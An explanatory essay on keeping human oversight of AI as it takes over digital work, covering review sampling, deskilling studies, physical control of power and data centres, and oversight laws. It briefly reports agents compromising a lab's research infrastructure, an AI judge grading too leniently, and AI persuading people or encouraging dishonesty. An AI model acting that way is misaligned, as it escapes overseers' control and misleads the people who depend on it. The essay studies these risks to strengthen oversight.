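More reliable AI solves only part of the problem. If faults became eight times rarer, the firm would be back to five faulty reports a day. But 20 reviewers would still see only 12% of the reports, so they would miss 4.6 of the five, nearly three times as many as when people wrote the reports.

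Rare faults are also harder to notice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for particular objects, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has approved 300 good reports in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

Still, people don't need to check every output. Factories test samples, and 480 random checks a day would reveal a doubled fault rate within about a week. Sampling works well for common faults that do limited harm, but a 12% sample would have at least an 88% chance of missing a single disastrous report.

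AI can also do a first round of checking and pass the doubtful cases to people. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, which its own engineers had missed. Most of the bugs would still have got through. AI reviewers can also be too lenient, as the Remote Labor Index's automated judge was, so people have to check the AI's reviews too, though that takes far less time than reading everything.

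### How involved are people now?

Companies that build AI have handed more of their digital work to AI than most companies have, so they give an early view of what happens to review. AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems.

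In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a month later that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both claims could be true if AI speeds up some steps while others limit overall progress, but they leave outsiders unsure how quickly the human role is shrinking.

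The 88% also doesn't mean that somebody carefully read 88% of the changes, because a person can steer an agent towards a goal without looking at its code. Someone who interrupts an agent may have changed her mind about what she wants rather than found a mistake.

The need for human intervention can fall quickly, based on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to a later OpenAI report, described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of such tasks without human help in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks of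 two to four hours, the share rose from 23% to 46%.

Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Watching a training run for signs of trouble is a kind of oversight, so AI is taking over some oversight work at OpenAI before it takes over some of the development work.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Nobody could follow that much work in detail. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no clear reason and they realize how little of the recent work they understood.

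A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who might object. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that small groups could then make large advances in AI with few internal checks. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Its managers might have worried much less about resignations if software could have done those employees' jobs.

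### Do people lose the skill to check?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken right afterwards without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

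Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did fairly well in the quiz, while those who let it write everything generally scored below 40%. These subgroups were small, and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions. The experiment also measured what people failed to learn in about an hour, not whether they lost skills they already had.

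Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, some of whom used a chatbot while practising maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints but not answers largely removed the harm.

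The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after four centres introduced an AI detection tool. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 of these unassisted procedures. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

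The fall of six percentage points could be from 1.6 to 10.5 points after allowing for chance. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences in the patients or the time of year could also explain some of the fall. The review found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians lost skills after using AI.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of a detection tool. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm.

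| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

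The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unassisted procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any lost skill may return once the tool is gone. That would help a hospital whose software fails for a month, but it is less reassuring for an economy in which AI keeps doing the work and nobody goes back to practising.

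Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. Supervising an AI system requires similar skills, and most office workers don't get the regular simulator training that pilots do.

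### Where would new reviewers come from?

Senior reviewers usually start as juniors. A trainee auditor learns to spot suspicious figures by spending years checking routine ones, and that work pays for her training. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo argue that AI can break this arrangement by making the trainee's routine work worthless to the firm before she has learned enough to be useful in other ways.

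Young Americans have been starting fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, though higher interest rates may explain part of that. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't, using records for about 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to introduce the technology. From early 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the fall came from slower hiring. Firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, but comparing junior and senior staff at the same firms rules out anything that hurt both equally.

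People also learn by asking colleagues for help, and they seem to be doing it less. At OpenAI, several teams that held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers probably got answers faster from AI. But a senior engineer who no longer hears the questions has fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

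The economist Enrique Ide estimates that automating entry-level work could lower long-run US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, because fewer beginners would pick up what experts know but can't easily write down. His model doesn't measure oversight, but losing that knowledge would also make it harder for people to oversee AI.

A profession that nobody new joined would take a long time to run out of experienced people. If careers last about 35 years, retirement would remove roughly 3% of the original workforce a year, leaving about 70% after a decade. Over an interval of five to fifteen years, the more immediate danger is that experienced people move to other work and get out of practice. The lack of juniors would matter most at the end of the interval, when machines were taking over physical work too.

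### What AI still needs human hands for

AI runs on chips, electricity and buildings that people maintain. If they refused, the effect would depend on where they worked.

| Place | What people still do | How soon a refusal would affect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations and grids | Operate and repair turbines, pumps and switchgear, refuel reactors, mend lines | Minutes if operators cut the supply, weeks or more if they only stop repairs |
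| Chip plants | Install and repair machines, handle chemicals and gases, trace contamination | Months, because existing chips keep running |
| Data centres | Replace failed chips and cables, maintain cooling and backup power, install new servers | Minutes if staff switch off the power, months if they only stop repairs |

The times are rough estimates. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, has needed about 250 engineers and six months to assemble one of its newest models at a customer's plant. If those engineers refused to do the work, they would delay new chips but would not stop any AI system already in use.

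Refusing to repair a data centre would also take effect slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and problems with the chips caused 58.7% of them. At that rate, even if every chip problem had ruined a chip and nobody had replaced any, only about a tenth of the chips would have failed within a year. Software restarted the training after nearly every interruption, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times.

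The argument that this dependence acts as a check on AI rests mostly on the power supply. People can switch off an AI system's electricity without understanding the system, and robots can't turn it back on while people control the switches. Thousands of people have access to some part of the power system, so an AI company couldn't easily be sure that all of them would cooperate. Many data centres have batteries and diesel generators, but people maintain those too.

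Electricity workers have used this leverage before. In May 1974, loyalists in Northern Ireland went on strike against a power-sharing government of unionists and nationalists. Power-station workers cut the electricity supply, and the British army couldn't run the stations without them. The government collapsed after two weeks. It had come from an election, so the case also shows that people with this leverage may use it against the wrong target.

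Shutting AI down would become more disruptive as it took over more digital work. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. If AI were running payrolls, hospital records and bank transfers, switching it off could do more damage than that within hours, so workers would hesitate to do it unless the danger was obvious.

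So far, the people who stop AI systems have mostly been digital workers. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down part of its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Staff had found the problem and had the authority to act, and they did not need anyone to physically disconnect equipment.

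OpenAI's figures also show that work can shift elsewhere when only part of it is stopped. When the company restricted its most capable class of model in August, computing power for one type of training on that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the decline by giving more to other models. A walkout at one data centre could have a similarly small overall effect if the owner moved the work to another.

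### Would those workers know when to refuse?

Physical workers may see only their own step of a larger task. During the Second World War, thousands of operators at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials and turned knobs to enrich uranium for an atomic bomb. They did the job well, but most learned its purpose only when the bomb was dropped on Hiroshima. An AI system that directed people through earpieces could divide work even more finely, giving each person one instruction at a time.

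Software already manages many workers this way. A 2016 study of Uber drivers by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark found that the app withheld a passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the trip. In a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, 90% of American firms used at least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff automatically, compared with 40% in Japan. Some of these tools are ordinary, such as shift-planning software. But more than a quarter of managers said they couldn't easily follow the tools' logic, and their staff probably understand even less.

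Workers directed by software can still organise. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at an airport near Washington regularly switched off their apps at the same moment, which made the software raise fares, then switched them back on. They could do this because they waited in the same car park and could see the price change. Technicians who work in different countries for different contractors have no shared place to gather. Those who service a chip machine in Taiwan may never speak to those who run the generators in Texas, and if one group refuses, the others have no reason to follow unless they hear about it and believe it.

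Companies can also pay people well enough to discourage questions, and AI can persuade them directly. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate social issues online against a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Models have improved a lot since both studies.

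Changing someone's opinion on a policy is easier than getting a technician to ignore a safety rule, but AI advice can affect conduct too. In an experiment by Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues, people were paid more for reporting higher die rolls. Those who read AI-written advice encouraging them to lie were more dishonest than those who got no advice, and human-written advice had about the same effect. Knowing that the advice came from AI made little difference.

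A worker may not need persuading if she thinks the instruction comes from her boss. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance director and several colleagues. A data-centre technician told urgently to cut the power, or told to leave it on, would have the same difficulty knowing whom to believe.

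Even a worker who knows that something is wrong may lack the authority to act. At American nuclear plants, a licensed operator must always be at the controls and can shut down the reactor if safety requires it. No comparable rule covers AI data centres. California passed a law in 2025 that protects AI company employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. The law would not protect an electrician working for a contractor.

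### Laws that require a human decision

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. The duty applies to uses the law calls high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, safety systems for electricity supply, and software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August of that year to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

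The Act covers overseers' knowledge and authority but sets no minimum time for each decision. Most digital work, including programming inside an AI company, isn't on its high-risk list. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, gives overseers stronger authority. Under it, only a person may decide to close a platform worker's account, and the company can't punish staff who overrule the software.

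Human review of software's decisions can become a formality when reviewers have too little time. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours altogether. Spending 15 minutes on each would have taken 75,000 hours.

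Experienced reviewers catch more errors but still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The researchers had planted wrong suggestions in about a quarter of the cases. Errors would be rarer in real use, and radiologists might be even less alert to them.

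Reviewers help most when they are better at the task than the machine. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse, presumably by overruling it at the wrong times.

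AI will be better than most reviewers at a growing number of tasks, which is awkward for laws that require a person to approve every decision. People may do more good by checking things that don't require them to outperform the AI, such as whether it is pursuing the right goal, who gains and loses from its decisions, and whether it has exceeded its permissions. For example, a hospital manager who reads scans badly can still notice that software is sending fewer poor patients for treatment.

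Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people could do what the policies required. He worries that a nominal human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. He proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a system, for instance by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Planted errors would also keep reviewers alert and in practice.

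### Connecting the people who know with the people who can stop it

While AI does most digital work and people still do most physical work, the people who can tell that an AI system is dangerous and the people who can cut its power would mostly be different people. A physical check would work only if those who can cut the power had a reason to trust those who can recognize the danger.

Outside experts could provide the warning, but at present they depend on the companies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping competitors, but everyone else, including the staff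 of its data centres, has to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR also had no power to order anything to stop.

Federal law requires American mine inspectors to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year, and an inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out at once. A similar inspectorate for AI would need enough qualified staff to read the logs regularly, and the right to order a shutdown. On-site workers carrying out the order would need legal protection and a way to confirm that it was genuine, such as a call to a known inspector or a visit in person.

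It would be easiest to set up early in the interval, while many experienced programmers and analysts are looking for work and still in practice. The inspectors would need regular work without AI to keep their skills, as pilots need time in a simulator.
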